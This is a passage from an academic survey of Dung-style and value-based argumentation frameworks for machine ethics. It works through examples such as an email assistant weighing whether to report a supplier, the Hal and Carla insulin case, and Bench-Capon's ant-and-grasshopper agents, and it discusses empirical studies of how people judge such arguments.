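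Without both (c) and (e), the conclusion is to stay silent. Argument (d) defeats (a), the case for reporting. Since (a) was the only argument attacking (b), the rule about confidences, (b) becomes acceptable again, even though no new argument has been made for confidentiality. Researchers call this reinstatement.

Adding (f) reopens the question of whether the assistant should write to the regulator itself. Argument (f) is another way to respond to the danger and the laboratory report, and it casts doubt on neither. Only (a) attacks it. The grounded extension shrinks from {a, c, e} to {c, e}, so the assistant can accept that confidence is no obstacle and that there is further evidence, but not that it should write to the regulator itself.

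The mutual attack is a modelling decision. An assistant could tell both the user and the regulator, so if an analyst shortened (f) to "tell the user" and dropped the part about leaving the reporting to the user, there would be no reason to draw the arrows.

### When there are several extensions

Sometimes there are several extensions only because information is missing. In their paper on the value-driven agent, Liao and colleagues use a well-known example in which Quakers are usually pacifists, Republicans usually are not, and Richard Nixon was both a Quaker and a Republican. There are two preferred extensions, one for each conclusion, and the grounded extension is empty. Nixon either was a pacifist or wasn't, and a biographer could presumably find out which. The tie between (a) and (f) may also be due to missing information. If the user turned out to have known about the tests for months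 and hidden them, the analyst could add that as an attack on (f), and {a, c, e} plus the new argument would be the only preferred extension.

At other times the tie remains even when all the facts are known. This could be a true moral dilemma, in which the assistant does something wrong whichever option it takes, or both options could be acceptable, as when a person could give the same sum to either of two good charities. The two situations can have the same graph, but they differ in what the agent owes afterwards. Someone who had to break one duty to keep another may owe an apology or compensation, while the person who picked one charity owes the other nothing. An analyst who wants to mark this difference has to do it outside Dung's theory.

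*The Jiminy Advisor* (Liao et al.) points out that methods for combining people's preferences, such as voting, produce ties too. A tie may be more informative than a forced answer, at least if a person is available to break it.

A tie can also come from how somebody drew the graph. In Jeromela's dilemma, an autonomous car with one passenger is in a two-lane tunnel when a drunk driver swerves into its lane. If the car stays in its lane, its passenger and the drunk driver will die. If it changes lanes, both will live but it will kill a motorcyclist. Jeromela begins with seven arguments, which in shortened form are:

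1. The car should take no action that kills someone.
2. The car should change lanes, because fewer people will die.
3. Staying in lane also kills someone, namely the passenger.
4. The passenger would die through inaction, which is less bad than killing through action.
5. The car should put its passenger first, because otherwise people won't buy such cars and the roads will be more dangerous.
6. Changing lanes saves a drunk driver who may crash again.
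7. A further crash is only possible, while an extra death now is certain.

Arguments 1 and 2 attack each other. The other attacks are 3 on 1, 4 on 3, 5 on 4, 2 on 5, 6 on 2, and 7 on 6. Jeromela then ranks the values behind the arguments, but Dung's definitions can be applied before that step. The grounded extension is {7}, which doesn't settle what the car should do. The only preferred extension is {2, 4, 7}, so the car should change lanes and kill the motorcyclist.

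But Jeromela says that argument 1 could reasonably attack argument 5 as well, and leaves that attack out to keep the graph manageable. Adding it makes {1, 4, 7} a second preferred extension, because argument 1 then defends argument 4 against argument 5, and argument 4 defends argument 1 against argument 3. Staying in lane is then as defensible as changing lanes, so the motorcyclist's prospects depend on whether the graph includes that one attack. Before relying on a verdict, an analyst should check whether it survives adding or removing each doubtful attack.

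### Cautious and permissive acceptance

When a graph has several extensions, its user has to decide how many of them an argument must belong to in order to be accepted. Cautious (or sceptical) acceptance requires an argument to be in every extension, while permissive (or credulous) acceptance requires it to be in at least one. With (f) in the graph, and using preferred extensions, (c) and (e) meet the cautious standard, (a) and (f) meet only the permissive one, and (b) and (d) meet neither.

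Each policy has a drawback. A cautious assistant does nothing about the supplier until somebody breaks the tie, even though both remaining options are better than silence. A permissive assistant accepts both (a) and (f) but cannot act on both, so it has to choose one extension and stay with it.

A reasonable compromise is to be cautious about facts and permissive about actions. There is no good reason to believe one side over the other when the evidence is tied. But if two actions are equally justified and doing nothing is worse than either, it makes sense to pick one. Caution is still appropriate when an action is irreversible. For example, an assistant that tells the user first can still write to the regulator later, but it can't take back a report the regulator has read.

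Even cautious acceptance under preferred extensions can settle questions that the grounded extension leaves open. Suppose an auditor says that the supplier's tests were honest because the auditor watched them. One colleague says the auditor was in Oslo that day, and another says Lisbon. The colleagues' statements attack each other, and both attack the auditor's. Each of the two preferred extensions contains one colleague's statement and so excludes the auditor's. The grounded extension is empty, so it leaves all three statements undecided. The conclusion that the auditor wasn't there is called a floating conclusion, because it follows whichever colleague is right. The philosopher John Horty reported in 2002 that most people who heard an example of his were suspicious of such conclusions. Their suspicion is reasonable, because witnesses who contradict each other about the city may both be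 wrong that the auditor was away.

### What it costs to compute

All of this is easy with five arguments, but a machine that builds arguments from many rules may have thousands. It can still find the grounded extension easily, because the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of arguments. The same is true of checking whether a given set is admissible or stable.

Deciding whether an argument belongs to at least one preferred extension is NP-complete. An admissible set containing the argument can be checked quickly, but no known method finds one quickly in every graph. Deciding whether a graph has a stable extension is also NP-complete. Deciding whether an argument belongs to every preferred extension is harder still. A counterexample would be a preferred extension without the argument, but confirming that a set is preferred means ruling out every larger admissible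 set that contains it. This problem is among the hardest in the class Π₂ᵖ, which is one level above NP and coNP.

Listing all the extensions can be impractical because there are so many. Twenty unrelated disputes, each between two arguments that attack each other, produce 2²⁰ preferred extensions, which is more than a million. These are worst cases, and programs often do much better on the graphs that come up in practice. Still, a designer might choose the grounded extension because it is fast to compute. The assistant would then decline to take sides in every tie, which is a moral policy even if the designer chose it only for speed.

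### Whether people reason this way

Dung wanted to understand how people argue as well as to program computers to do it, so it is fair to ask whether people accept the arguments they should accept under his theory. Rahwan, Madakkatel and colleagues (2010), in *Behavioral Experiments for Assessing the Abstract Argumentation Semantics of Reinstatement*, began by testing reinstatement. They showed twenty people in offices, shopping malls and other open spaces in Dubai six sets of three short arguments. In one set, argument A was that the battery of Alex's car isn't working, so the car will halt. Argument B was that the battery was changed today, so it is working. Argument C was that the garage was closed today, so the battery was not changed.

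Participants rated the conclusion of A from 1 (certainly false) to 7 (certainly true). The average was 5.9 when they saw A alone, 4.0 when they saw A and B, and 5.2 when they saw all three. Defending A with C therefore restored only 1.2 of the 1.9 points lost when B was added. On Dung's account, A is just as acceptable with B and C in the graph as it is alone.

A second study, with 47 people, compared this pattern with one in which two arguments attack B and also attack each other, like the auditor's colleagues. Confidence in A recovered about equally in both. The grounded extension is empty in the second pattern, so Rahwan and colleagues took the result as evidence for preferred extensions. The evidence is fairly weak, because a study with about two dozen people in each group could easily miss a real difference.

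Rahwan and colleagues suggested that the recovery was incomplete because people initially keep their doubts to themselves for the sake of the experiment, and stop doing so once the experimenter raises an objection. Bezou Vrakatseli and colleagues tested this idea online, recruiting 130 people for each of three experiments. They reproduced the original effect, with ratings of 5.61 for A alone and 5.21 after the defence. If the explanation were right, people who saw all three arguments at once should have given higher ratings, since no objection would interrupt them, but their average was 5.12. A third group first read general versions of the arguments, such as the rule that a car will halt if its battery isn't working. This group gave higher ratings throughout, but the gap remained.

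Participants may also have had a different graph in mind. "The battery is working" and "the battery is not working" contradict each other, so a participant might reasonably think that the attack runs both ways, in which case A is no longer safe. Guillaume, Cramer and colleagues (2022), in *Reasoning on conflicting information*, dealt with this by asking 130 students to draw the arrows themselves before judging the arguments. The students worked alone, then in small-group discussions, then alone again. They drew 64 per cent of the expected attacks at first and 80 per cent after the discussion.

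The students' final judgements matched preferred extensions 68 per cent of the time and the grounded extension 49 per cent of the time, where guessing would score 33. CF2, a less familiar method, did slightly better at 72 per cent. It drops the requirement that accepted arguments defend themselves. It follows the arrows through the graph, and wherever arguments attack one another in a circle, it accepts as many as it can without conflict and deletes whatever those attack. If three employees accuse one another in a circle and all three contradict a fourth, CF2 rejects the fourth person's statement, while Dung's methods leave it undecided. Most students rejected the argument in that position after discussion. However, the experiment tested this pattern with only one set of arguments and 25 students, and the experimenters had told everyone that there was a single correct answer.

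Oddly, the experimenters' graphs predicted the students' judgements better than the students' own drawings did (72 per cent against 64 with CF2). This gives some reason to doubt that drawing graphs will help people deliberate better, because a person may draw one set of conflicts and then judge by another.

In *Technical report of "Empirical Study on Human Evaluation of Complex Argumentation Frameworks"*, Cramer and Guillaume (2019) gave 61 students twelve larger graphs, with up to eight arguments each. The arguments were about buried treasure on an imaginary island where some islanders lie, so students could not rely on outside knowledge. This time the grounded extension did as well as CF2. Each matched about 75 per cent of the answers, against 68 per cent for preferred extensions. But the grounded extension left 48 of the 60 arguments undecided, so a student who ticked "undecided" at any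 sign of difficulty would match it almost perfectly. Of the 49 students whose answers were mostly coherent, 22 fitted that pattern, and CF2 was the best predictor for the other 27. Cramer and Guillaume think that many students resorted to the simple strategy because the task was hard.

Examples about buried treasure and car batteries are far removed from ethics. Polberg and Hunter's *Empirical Evaluation of Abstract Argumentation* (2017) makes the related criticism that Rahwan's dialogues were short and unlikely to touch anybody's personal views. In Polberg and Hunter's own study, participants' judgements did depend on what they already knew. Moral arguments touch personal views almost by definition. One of the eight argument sets in the online experiments concerned animal testing, and people's ratings of it were in line with the rest, which is mildly encouraging but only one case.

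It is also unclear how much such findings should matter to someone who wants to know which arguments people ought to accept. Bezou Vrakatseli and colleagues compare this to probability theory, which nobody revises to fit the mistakes people frequently make. They concede that a theory of reasoning should use concepts people find natural, and the experiments suggest that attack and defence are natural enough.

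Rahwan and colleagues concluded from their results that software that argues with people may do better to avoid topics that could reveal an objection, even one it can answer well, because the objection can still leave people less convinced. This may suit a sales program, but it would be bad advice for the mail assistant, which would then recommend reporting the supplier without mentioning (d), since the manager might end up less confident even after hearing (e) in reply. The manager probably should be less confident, because the case for reporting depends on a single email attachment. Someone who has seen (d) and (e) knows this and can ask whether the attachment is genuine before anyone writes to the regulator.

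## Arguments that appeal to different values

Without argument (c) in the graph, the case for reporting the supplier and the case for keeping the firm's confidence attack each other, and Dung's definitions favour neither. But a manager who cares more about lives than about confidences would favour reporting the supplier. In *Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks*, Bench-Capon describes a similar dispute over income tax. One person wants to raise it to promote equality, and another objects that enterprise should be rewarded. Each can accept that the other has a good argument and still disagree, because they rank equality and enterprise differently. They might go on disagreeing even if they knew all the effects of the tax.

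### Audiences

Bench-Capon keeps Dung's set of arguments and set of attacks R. He adds a set of values, a function val that gives each argument one of those values, and a set of audiences. An audience is a party identified by how it ranks the values. The idea of an audience comes from the legal philosopher Chaïm Perelman, who thought that a judge may find both sides' arguments sound and must then decide by the values that the law is supposed to protect. *Disagree and Commit* (2025) points out that different rankings can also represent different perspectives within one agent.

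The central definition, from Bench-Capon, in *Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-based Argumentation Frameworks*, is of defeat for an audience:

x defeats y for audience p if (x, y) ∈ R and p does not prefer val(y) to val(x).

An attack fails only if the audience strictly prefers the value of the attacked argument to that of the attacking argument. If the two values are equal, or the audience has no preference between them, the attack succeeds. Deleting the failed attacks and applying Dung's definitions to the arguments and attacks that remain shows what the audience should accept.

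In the supplier case, again leaving out (c), (a) promotes life and (b) promotes confidentiality. An audience that puts life first deletes (b)'s attack on (a) and accepts {a, e}, so it favours reporting. An audience that puts confidentiality first deletes (a)'s attack on (b) and accepts {b, e}. Each audience has only one preferred extension, as does any audience that ranks all the values strictly, unless there is a circle of attacks among arguments that share a single value. Any other circle must include an attack by an argument with a lower-ranked value on one with a higher-ranked value, and the circle breaks because that attack fails.

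### Some audiences or all of them

An argument is subjectively acceptable if at least one audience accepts it, and objectively acceptable if every audience does. Bench-Capon illustrates the difference with a case that the legal theorists Coleman and Christie had discussed. Hal, a diabetic, loses his insulin through no fault of his own. He enters the house of Carla, another diabetic, while she is out, and uses some of hers. There are four arguments, each of which attacks the one before it:

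- Necessity (value: life): people may use the property of others to save their own lives.
- Ownership (value: property): it is wrong to infringe someone's property rights.
- Compensation (value: property): if Hal pays Carla, he has not infringed her rights.
- Poverty (value: life): nobody should die for being poor, so Hal could take the insulin even if he couldn't pay, and he therefore has no duty to pay even if he can.

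On Dung's definitions, poverty defeats compensation, so ownership is accepted and defeats necessity, the argument that Hal may take the insulin. The result changes when an audience ranks the values behind the arguments. An audience that puts life first still accepts ownership, but ownership can no longer defeat necessity. An audience that puts property first accepts compensation, which defeats ownership, so necessity is again accepted. Both audiences therefore agree that Hal may take the insulin and disagree only about whether he has to pay.

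"Objectively acceptable" is a misleading name for this, because it means only that every ranking gives the same result for the arguments on the list. Bench-Capon then adds the objection that Hal is endangering Carla's life. An audience that puts life first now rejects the necessity argument, so it is no longer objectively acceptable.

Checking every audience can also take a long time. Five values can be strictly ranked in 120 ways, and ten in more than three and a half million. Atkinson and Bench-Capon report in *Value-based Argumentation* that deciding whether some audience accepts an argument is NP-complete, and deciding whether every audience does is coNP-complete. Bench-Capon expects this to matter little in practice, because many disputes involve only two values.

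### Why facts come first

Arguments about what happened also need a value, so Bench-Capon gives them the value "fact" and requires every audience to rank it first. Suppose the mail assistant has argument (d), that the evidence doesn't establish falsification, but does not have the laboratory report. If an audience could rank life above fact, it could keep (a) by denying that (d) defeats it. That would treat concern for victims as evidence that there are victims, which Bench-Capon calls wishful thinking.

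Atkinson and Bench-Capon explain the rule using the philosopher John Searle's notion of direction of fit. Beliefs have to fit the world, but people act to make the world fit their desires. The supplier either falsified the tests or didn't, regardless of what anyone prefers. What happens next is undecided, and reasonable people may want different outcomes. So no ranking of values can settle a dispute about the facts. If two laboratories contradict each other, their reports attack each other with equal value, so the tie remains for every audience.

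Somebody still has to decide which arguments are factual, and that decision may change the verdict. If (c) is put back into the graph as an argument that promotes life, an audience that puts confidentiality first accepts {b, c, e}. That audience keeps the firm's confidence while agreeing that the duty of confidence does not cover a case like this one, which makes little sense. If (c) has the top rank instead, it defeats (b) for every audience, and reporting becomes objectively acceptable. The second treatment seems better, because (c) is about how far the duty of confidence extends, not how much it matters. In ASPIC+, undercutting attacks likewise succeed regardless of preferences.

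A similar choice arises in *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (2025), which models a dispute between a bank and a customer over an unauthorised payment. Customer protection is the highest-ranked value, so the customer's arguments win, and a reader can predict this before looking at all the arguments. One of the bank's arguments is that the customer negligently shared their credentials. The paper assigns this argument the value of due diligence, so it cannot defeat an argument from customer protection. But the argument is partly a claim of fact, and if the paper had treated it as one, it would have outranked all the customer's arguments.

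### Hal and Carla with four starting points

Atkinson and Bench-Capon returned to Hal and Carla in 2008, in work intended to let autonomous software agents reason about moral problems. In their version, Hal will die unless he takes Carla's insulin, and he has no time to buy any. Carla will need hers later. The example involves two values for each person, life and freedom. A person loses life by dying and freedom by running out of money. LH and FH stand for Hal's life and freedom, and LC and FC for Carla's. Atkinson and Bench-Capon assume that everyone ranks a person's life above that same person's freedom, because a dead person cannot exercise freedom.

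What Hal should do depends on who has money. In state q0 neither of them has any, in q1 only Carla does, in q2 only Hal does, and in q3 both do. There are thirteen arguments, built with the scheme for practical reasoning, and five of them decide most of the results:

- A1 (LH): Hal should take the insulin, because otherwise he will die.
- A2 (LC): if Carla has no money, Hal should not take it, because she could not replace it and would die.
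- A3 (LC and FC): Hal should take the insulin and compensate Carla.
- A5 (LC and FH): Hal should take the insulin and Carla should buy more.
- A11 (FC): if Carla has money and Hal has none, Hal should not take the insulin, because replacing it would leave her with nothing.

A2 and A11 attack A1. A3 and A5 both attack A2, and they attack each other because they differ on who should pay. Most of the remaining arguments are factual claims about who has money, and these outrank the other arguments. A12 is the argument that Hal should not compensate Carla because he would lose his own freedom. The paper lists A12 as an attack on A5, but the results make sense only if it attacks A3.

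The conditions for accepting A1 and A3 are:

| State | Who has money | Hal should take the insulin (A1) if | Hal should compensate Carla (A3) if |
|---|---|---|---|
| q0 | Neither | LH > LC > FC | Never |
| q1 | Carla | LH > FC | Never |
| q2 | Hal | LH > FC | LC > FH |
| q3 | Both | LH > FC | FC > FH (if FH > FC, A5 holds instead) |

In q0, nobody can replace the insulin, so nothing defeats A2. Hal can justify taking the insulin only by ranking his life above Carla's. In q1, Carla can buy more, so A2 no longer applies and only her money weighs against his life. In q2, A3 defeats A2 if Hal values Carla's life above his own money. In q3, nobody has to die, and they only have to settle who pays.

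The condition for A1 in q2 and q3 looks like a slip. The condition comes from A11, which applies only if Hal has no money, but he has money in these states. The slip affects only audiences that rank Carla's freedom above Hal's life.

In q1, an audience can accept both A1, a reason to take the insulin, and A11, a reason not to, because A11's attack fails but nothing defeats A11. Atkinson and Bench-Capon call such an argument ineffective, meaning that Hal doesn't act on it but it is still a reason. Dung's theory simply rejects an argument that loses. Keeping the argument has the advantage of recording what Carla has lost. The record can also help with a choice. In a later example from Atkinson and Bench-Capon, a government can reduce road deaths with speed cameras, which intrude on privacy, or by educating drivers. If it ranks life above privacy and can afford both, they would choose education,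 because then nobody has to override the objection about privacy.

### Five ways to rank two people

The table does not say how Hal should rank the values. Atkinson and Bench-Capon think that morality requires treating people equally, so that the two lives rank equal, the two freedoms rank equal, and life ranks above freedom. Their thought is that anyone might have been the one to lose the insulin. They compare this impartial ranking with four that favour one person. Applying the conditions to each ranking gives these results for a Hal who knows all the facts:

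| Hal's ranking | Order | q0 | q1 | q2 | q3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impartial | (LH = LC) > (FH = FC) | Leave it | Take it | Take it and pay | Take it; may pay |
| Self-interested | LH > LC > FH > FC | Take it | Take it | Take it and pay | Take it |
| Selfish | LH > FH > LC > FC | Take it | Take it | Take it | Take it |
| Noble | LC > LH > FC > FH | Leave it | Take it | Take it and pay | Take it and pay |
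| Sacrificial | LC > FC > LH > FH | Leave it | Leave it | Take it and pay | Take it and pay |

A self-interested Hal favours himself only when the same value is at stake for both people, so he will spend money to save Carla's life. A selfish Hal won't, so she dies in q2. At the other extreme, a sacrificial Hal dies in q1 so that Carla doesn't have to pay for insulin.

The impartial row shows the moral verdict of a neutral, all-knowing observer. Hal must take the insulin in every state except q0, and must pay only in q2. In q3 the impartial ranking gives two preferred extensions, one with A3 and one with A5, so he may choose whether to pay.

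### When Hal does not know Carla's means

Hal knows whether he has money, but not whether Carla has any. If he has none, he could be in q0 or q1, and if he has some, he could be in q2 or q3. Atkinson and Bench-Capon therefore say that a ranking justifies an action only if the action is supported in every preferred extension, in every state Hal might be in. An action that the impartial ranking justifies is obligatory. If the impartial ranking does not settle the matter, an action is excusable if the self-interested ranking justifies it, praiseworthy if the noble one does, and supererogatory, or beyond the call of duty, if the sacrificial one does. An action that only the selfish ranking justifies may be prudent but is not morally permissible.

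Suppose Hal has no money. Under both the impartial and noble rankings, he should leave the insulin in q0 and take it in q1, but this doesn't help him if he can't tell which state he is in. The self-interested ranking justifies taking it in both states, so taking it is excusable. Only the sacrificial ranking justifies leaving it in both. Atkinson and Bench-Capon think it would be impossibly demanding to expect Hal to die when Carla might lose only money, and that seems right.

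If Hal does have money, the impartial ranking obliges him to take the insulin but doesn't settle whether he should pay, because in q3 he need not. He could justify keeping his money in both q2 and q3 only by ranking it above Carla's life, as only the selfish ranking does. Atkinson and Bench-Capon conclude that he should take the insulin and pay. He may turn out to have paid unnecessarily, but he won't have risked leaving her to die.

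These grades are an ingenious use of the framework, but they don't always match the ordinary meanings of the words. When Hal has money, paying counts as praiseworthy because the noble ranking justifies it, yet it is also the only permissible choice. People aren't usually praised for doing the least that morality allows. "Supererogatory" is also a poor description of a penniless Hal leaving the insulin. He gives up his life, and if Carla turns out to have money, an impartial observer would have told him not to do it. Atkinson and Bench-Capon acknowledge this problem and call the sacrifice an unnecessary waste.

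They also ask what law would suit people in Hal's position. A legislature that must treat citizens equally can use only the impartial ranking, and none of the four laws they consider is both even-handed and effective in every state. The most attractive one permits Hal to take the insulin and obliges him to compensate Carla if he can. It leads to a good outcome in every state, but it favours Carla in q3, where either of them could pay. They think a legislature might accept this in order to restrain a selfish Hal in q2. A designer who must write one rule for many software agents would face much the same choice.

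In one of their computer simulations, the state was a third agent that could supply insulin and impose fines. If Hal expected the state to give Carla insulin, he compensated her voluntarily only if he was noble or sacrificial. His ranking had not changed, but her life was no longer in danger, so a self-interested Hal was comparing only his money with hers. A ranking that leads to decent behaviour in one setting may therefore lead to meaner behaviour in another.

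### Small risks and large losses

A ranking of values shows which value matters more, but not how much of either is at stake. Suppose the assistant finds a message in which a clerk mentions standing on a swivel chair to change a light bulb, which carries some risk to life. An audience that wants the assistant to report the supplier must rank life above confidentiality. Under that ranking, the argument for reporting the clerk also defeats the argument for discretion.

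Sadowski and Chudziak (2026), in *From Contexts to Values*, point out that an audience compares values, not individual attacks, so all the attacks by arguments with one value on arguments with another must succeed or fail together. Their example is a safety argument that defeats a cost argument during an incident but not during routine planning. One remedy is to let the audience change its ranking of values between contexts. They tested how often this would be enough on small graphs in which each attack could succeed in some contexts and fail in others. With three arguments and two contexts, a single assignment of values with a ranking for each context could reproduce the pattern in 10.5 per cent of cases. With five arguments, the figure was about 0.003 per cent of a random sample. They note that random graphs are not a model of real applications, where the patterns are presumably more orderly,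 but the result suggests that changing the ranking is a weaker remedy than it looks.

Another remedy is to divide a value into grades, so that serious danger to life ranks above confidentiality and slight danger ranks below it. Atkinson and Bench-Capon do something like this in a puzzle about a farmer who has to ferry a dog, a chicken and some seeds across a river. Returning to an earlier position and rowing something back are both bad for progress, but rowing something back is less bad, so they give it a separate value with a lower rank. This works well with a few grades, but with many, each argument may end up with its own value. Ranking the values would then amount to ranking the arguments, and would no longer explain why the audience prefers one argument to another.

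The same difficulty arises when actions affect different numbers of people. An argument that one action will save one life and an argument that another will save fifty both promote life, so the framework treats them as equally strong. Arguments that appeal to several values at once are also hard to weigh. Bench-Capon's definition gives each argument only one value, but A3 and A5 have two each. These two are easy to compare because both appeal to Carla's life and differ only in whose freedom they protect. It is less obvious how to compare an argument that promotes the values someone ranks first and fourth with one that promotes the second and third. *Preference based argumentation arguments supporting multiple values* extends the theory to arguments of this kind.

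The ranking also leaves out probability. A penniless Hal gets the same advice whether Carla is almost certainly rich or almost certainly as poor as he is. Because facts rank first, argument (d) defeats the case for reporting the supplier however many lives may be at stake, although a sensible person might act on weaker evidence when the danger is greater. The analyst can avoid this defeat by rewriting (a) to say that there is a serious chance of danger, but somebody still has to decide what counts as serious, which the ranking doesn't determine.

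Some researchers instead assign amounts to values. Morgan and Wyner's *A Review of AI Agent Reasoning with Values* surveyed 57 articles and found that the most common approach was to list values as separate items, often in order of preference. Functions that return a number were much less common. In *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making*, Marcos-Vidal, Abbo and Belpaeme (2026) rate how far an action promotes or violates each value for each person, and drop any effect below that person's threshold. The risk from the swivel chair would probably be dropped at this stage. The authors then compare one person's reasons with another's, deliberately ignoring how many reasons there are on each side. This follows the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who holds that an action is permissible if nobody could reasonably reject the principles that allow it. Amounts clearly handle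 the case of the clerk on the chair better than a bare ranking, but they are harder to defend, since people who agree that life matters more than privacy may not know how much more.

### Equal lives

Bench-Capon introduced rankings to break ties, but some ties return when the ranking is impartial. If Hal's freedom and Carla's freedom rank equal, then in q3 the arguments about who should pay defeat each other. Bench-Capon regards a circle of attacks within a single value as a sure sign of flawed reasoning. That is too strong, at least if it extends to values that rank equal, because two people can have equally good claims not to bear a cost. In q3 the tie does little harm, since either choice is acceptable. Hal and Carla might also split the cost, but the model contains no argument for that.

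The more troubling case is q0, where one of them has to die. Under the framework, Hal must leave the insulin, though one would expect a tie because the two lives rank equal. This happens because Atkinson and Bench-Capon have A2 attack A1 but have A1 attack nothing. An attack succeeds between equal values, so A2 defeats A1 and Hal dies. Yet when Atkinson and Bench-Capon discuss legislation, they say the law should be indifferent between Hal's death and Carla's.

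A defender of the verdict could point out that the insulin belongs to Carla, or that taking it would kill her whereas leaving it would only let Hal die. Those are serious reasons, but the model includes neither. It has no value for property and does not count Hal's breaking into a house against him. Since A1 and A2 recommend incompatible actions, it would also be natural to let each attack the other, as (a) and (b) do in the supplier case. The impartial ranking would then give two preferred extensions in q0, one in which Hal takes the insulin and one in which he leaves it.

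## Where the ranking of values comes from

Whether Hal may take Carla's insulin depends on how he ranks their lives and their money. Value-based argumentation shows what follows from a ranking, but somebody has to supply the ranking first. Atkinson and Bench-Capon justify the impartial ranking on the ground that anyone might have lost the insulin, which is a moral argument that is not in their graph. A designer who needs a ranking for the mail assistant could take it from a moral theory or from the law, argue for it, or try to replace it with numbers.

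### Three designers and a fable

In *Ethical Approaches and Autonomous Systems*, Bench-Capon (2019) asks how designers with different moral theories would build a software agent for the same situation. Consequentialists judge actions by their effects, deontologists by whether they conform to moral rules, and virtue ethicists by the virtues or vices they display. Only the designer holds the theory. The agents do no ethical reasoning of their own and only have to behave in a way that people would consider ethical in a human being. The deontological agent, for instance, obeys rules it did not discover, and does not do so out of respect for the moral law. Bench-Capon settles for this because people already need well-behaved machines, and he thought machines that are ethical in a stronger sense were perhaps a long way off.

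The situation comes from Aesop's fable of the ant and the grasshopper. In summer, each of two agents can work to build up a stock of food, or play, which is more pleasant. In winter, an agent that played has nothing to eat and must ask the other for food. An agent that worked has enough for both, but giving the surplus away means missing a feast. If it refuses, the other starves. If both played, both starve. The ant works and then refuses the grasshopper. In the parable of the prodigal son, which fits the same model, the father works and then feeds the son who played. The agents must therefore decide whether to work or play, and a worker must decide whether to give or refuse.

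| Design | Work or play? | Give or refuse? | How the agent chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consequentialist | Work, if life ranks above pleasure | Give once or twice, then refuse | It searches ahead and scores the outcomes |
| Deontological | Work, because a rule forbids play | Refuse, unless the player had a recognised excuse | It has only the actions that the rules permit |
| Virtue-ethical | Work, because play is imprudent or selfish | Refuse out of justice, or give for now out of tolerance | It evaluates arguments under a ranking of values or needs |

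The consequentialist agent works like a chess program, and its decisions are only as good as its model of the world. If the grasshopper has a gun, a person in the ant's place would see it and reconsider refusing to share. An ant whose model contains no guns will refuse anyway, and the grasshopper will shoot it.

The deontological agent is the easiest to build. The designer deletes the forbidden actions from its options, so it cannot consider playing. In Moor's terms it is an implicit ethical agent, like the cash machine. The drawback is that good rules sometimes ought to be broken. Bench-Capon and Modgil, in *Rules are Made to be Broken*, imagine bollards that keep vehicles out of a park to protect the people in it. If someone there has a heart attack, the bollards also keep out the ambulance, and although a designer can provide for ambulances, no designer can provide for every exception.

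The virtue-ethical design is Bench-Capon's own proposal, since he knew of few if any existing agents of this kind. He treats virtues and vices as preferences. An agent is selfish if it puts its own less basic needs before another's more basic ones, and altruistic if it does the opposite. The agent chooses actions using the scheme for practical reasoning and a value-based graph, so it can accept arguments from outside. For example, the grasshopper can tell the ant about the gun, and the ant can add the argument that it will die if it refuses. But the grasshopper may be bluffing, so the ant has to judge whom to believe and what risks to take. Bench-Capon admits that this extra reasoning may not be very reliable.

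He recommends rules for small, closed systems such as electronic auctions, consequentialist search for larger but still well-defined problems, and the virtue-ethical design for situations the designer cannot foresee. The mail assistant seems to belong in the last group, which most needs a ranking of values.

### From values to needs

Bench-Capon's consequentialist has difficulty with the first question. Playing brings pleasure and a risk of death, so it is wrong only if life ranks above pleasure, and not everyone ranks them that way. Achilles chose a short, glorious life over a long, obscure one, and nobody thought less of him for it. One could argue that the community will die out if everyone plays, but a strict hedonist might answer that a community can also prefer a short and merry life.

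Bench-Capon concludes that preferences among values are subjective, and looks for something more basic that everyone shares. He finds it in the psychologist Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of needs, which has five levels:

1. bodily needs, such as food and shelter
2. safety, including order and law
3. love and belonging
4. esteem
5. self-actualisation, or the fulfilment of one's potential

People should satisfy the lower levels of need first. Food is on level 1, a communal feast on level 3, and solitary play on level 5, or level 4 at best, so it is right to work. Software has no such needs, but it can respect those of the people around it.

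This is a reasonable answer to the summer question, and it doesn't depend on exactly where play is classified. If the grasshopper sang for friends, its play might move to level 3, which is still above food. But Maslow's theory of motivation describes which needs people attend to first, and it doesn't follow that they ought to follow that order. A hunger striker puts self-respect before food, and many people admire that. Bench-Capon doesn't defend the details of Maslow's list and says he wants only the general idea of a hierarchy. The order then needs some other defence, which he doesn't give.

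The winter question is harder. The player needs food, on level 1, and the worker would be giving up a feast, on level 3, so under the hierarchy the worker should give. Bench-Capon still thinks the worker must eventually refuse, because in simulations norms collapse when nobody punishes those who break them. But order and law are on level 2, so they too should give way to food. He could reply that more agents will starve later if idleness goes unpunished. That may be true, but the choice is then between one certain death and an unknown number of possible ones, and a list of levels, like a ranking of values, can't represent numbers or probabilities. Under a hierarchy that puts safety above trust, the mail assistant would also have to report the clerk on the swivel chair.

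Virtue ethics does not settle the winter question either. Bench-Capon says the choice between justice and a limited tolerance is a matter of preference, which will show something about the society that makes it. So his moral theories leave open the one ranking that determines whether the grasshopper lives.

### Rankings from courts and stories

Bench-Capon and Modgil would therefore look at the rankings that a society already has. Their minimum standard is that nobody may rank their own lesser values above the more important values of others. This rules out an ant that prefers its own pleasure to the grasshopper's life, but it leaves more than one acceptable ranking. Suppose the ant has agreed to pay the grasshopper in food for its singing, but the harvest fails and leaves only enough for one. The ant can keep its word and starve, or break it and live. Bench-Capon and Modgil think it could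 justify either choice.

Bench-Capon and Modgil suggest using court decisions to narrow the choice of ranking. Judges often decide a case by preferring one value to another, so a program can look for the ranking that best explains a set of decisions. A program called AGATHA forms a theory of the cases, then tries to find one that explains more of them. Bench-Capon and Modgil prefer such methods to ordinary data mining, which finds the rules with the most support in the data, because a single precedent can establish an exception in law. An agent deciding whether to break a rule needs to know about such exceptions.

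This assumes that a society's morality is at least compatible with its legal decisions. Bench-Capon and Modgil themselves mention Gandhi and Mandela, whose governments did not agree that their lawbreaking was justified. A program trained on those governments' court judgments would probably have sided with the governments.

Their other source is stories such as fables and parables, which are meant to recommend a ranking of values and usually present stark choices. But the two stories in the model recommend opposite rankings, since the ant refuses to help and the father helps. Bench-Capon and Modgil point out that the son repents, and that the father needs to show compassion only once. This is a fair way to reconcile the stories, but someone had to decide that repentance mattered, and the model would need an extension to represent it.

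An agent's behaviour also depends on how its designer labels the values that each action promotes. The ant's refusal is clearly wrong if it puts the ant's own pleasure above a life, but at least respectable if it puts justice above mercy. An agent with an impeccable ranking can therefore still behave badly if its designer chooses convenient labels. Verheij (2013), in *Arguments about Values*, proposes a formal language in which people can argue about whether accepting an argument really promotes a given value. Someone could then object that the ant is on its way to a feast and has little concern for justice.

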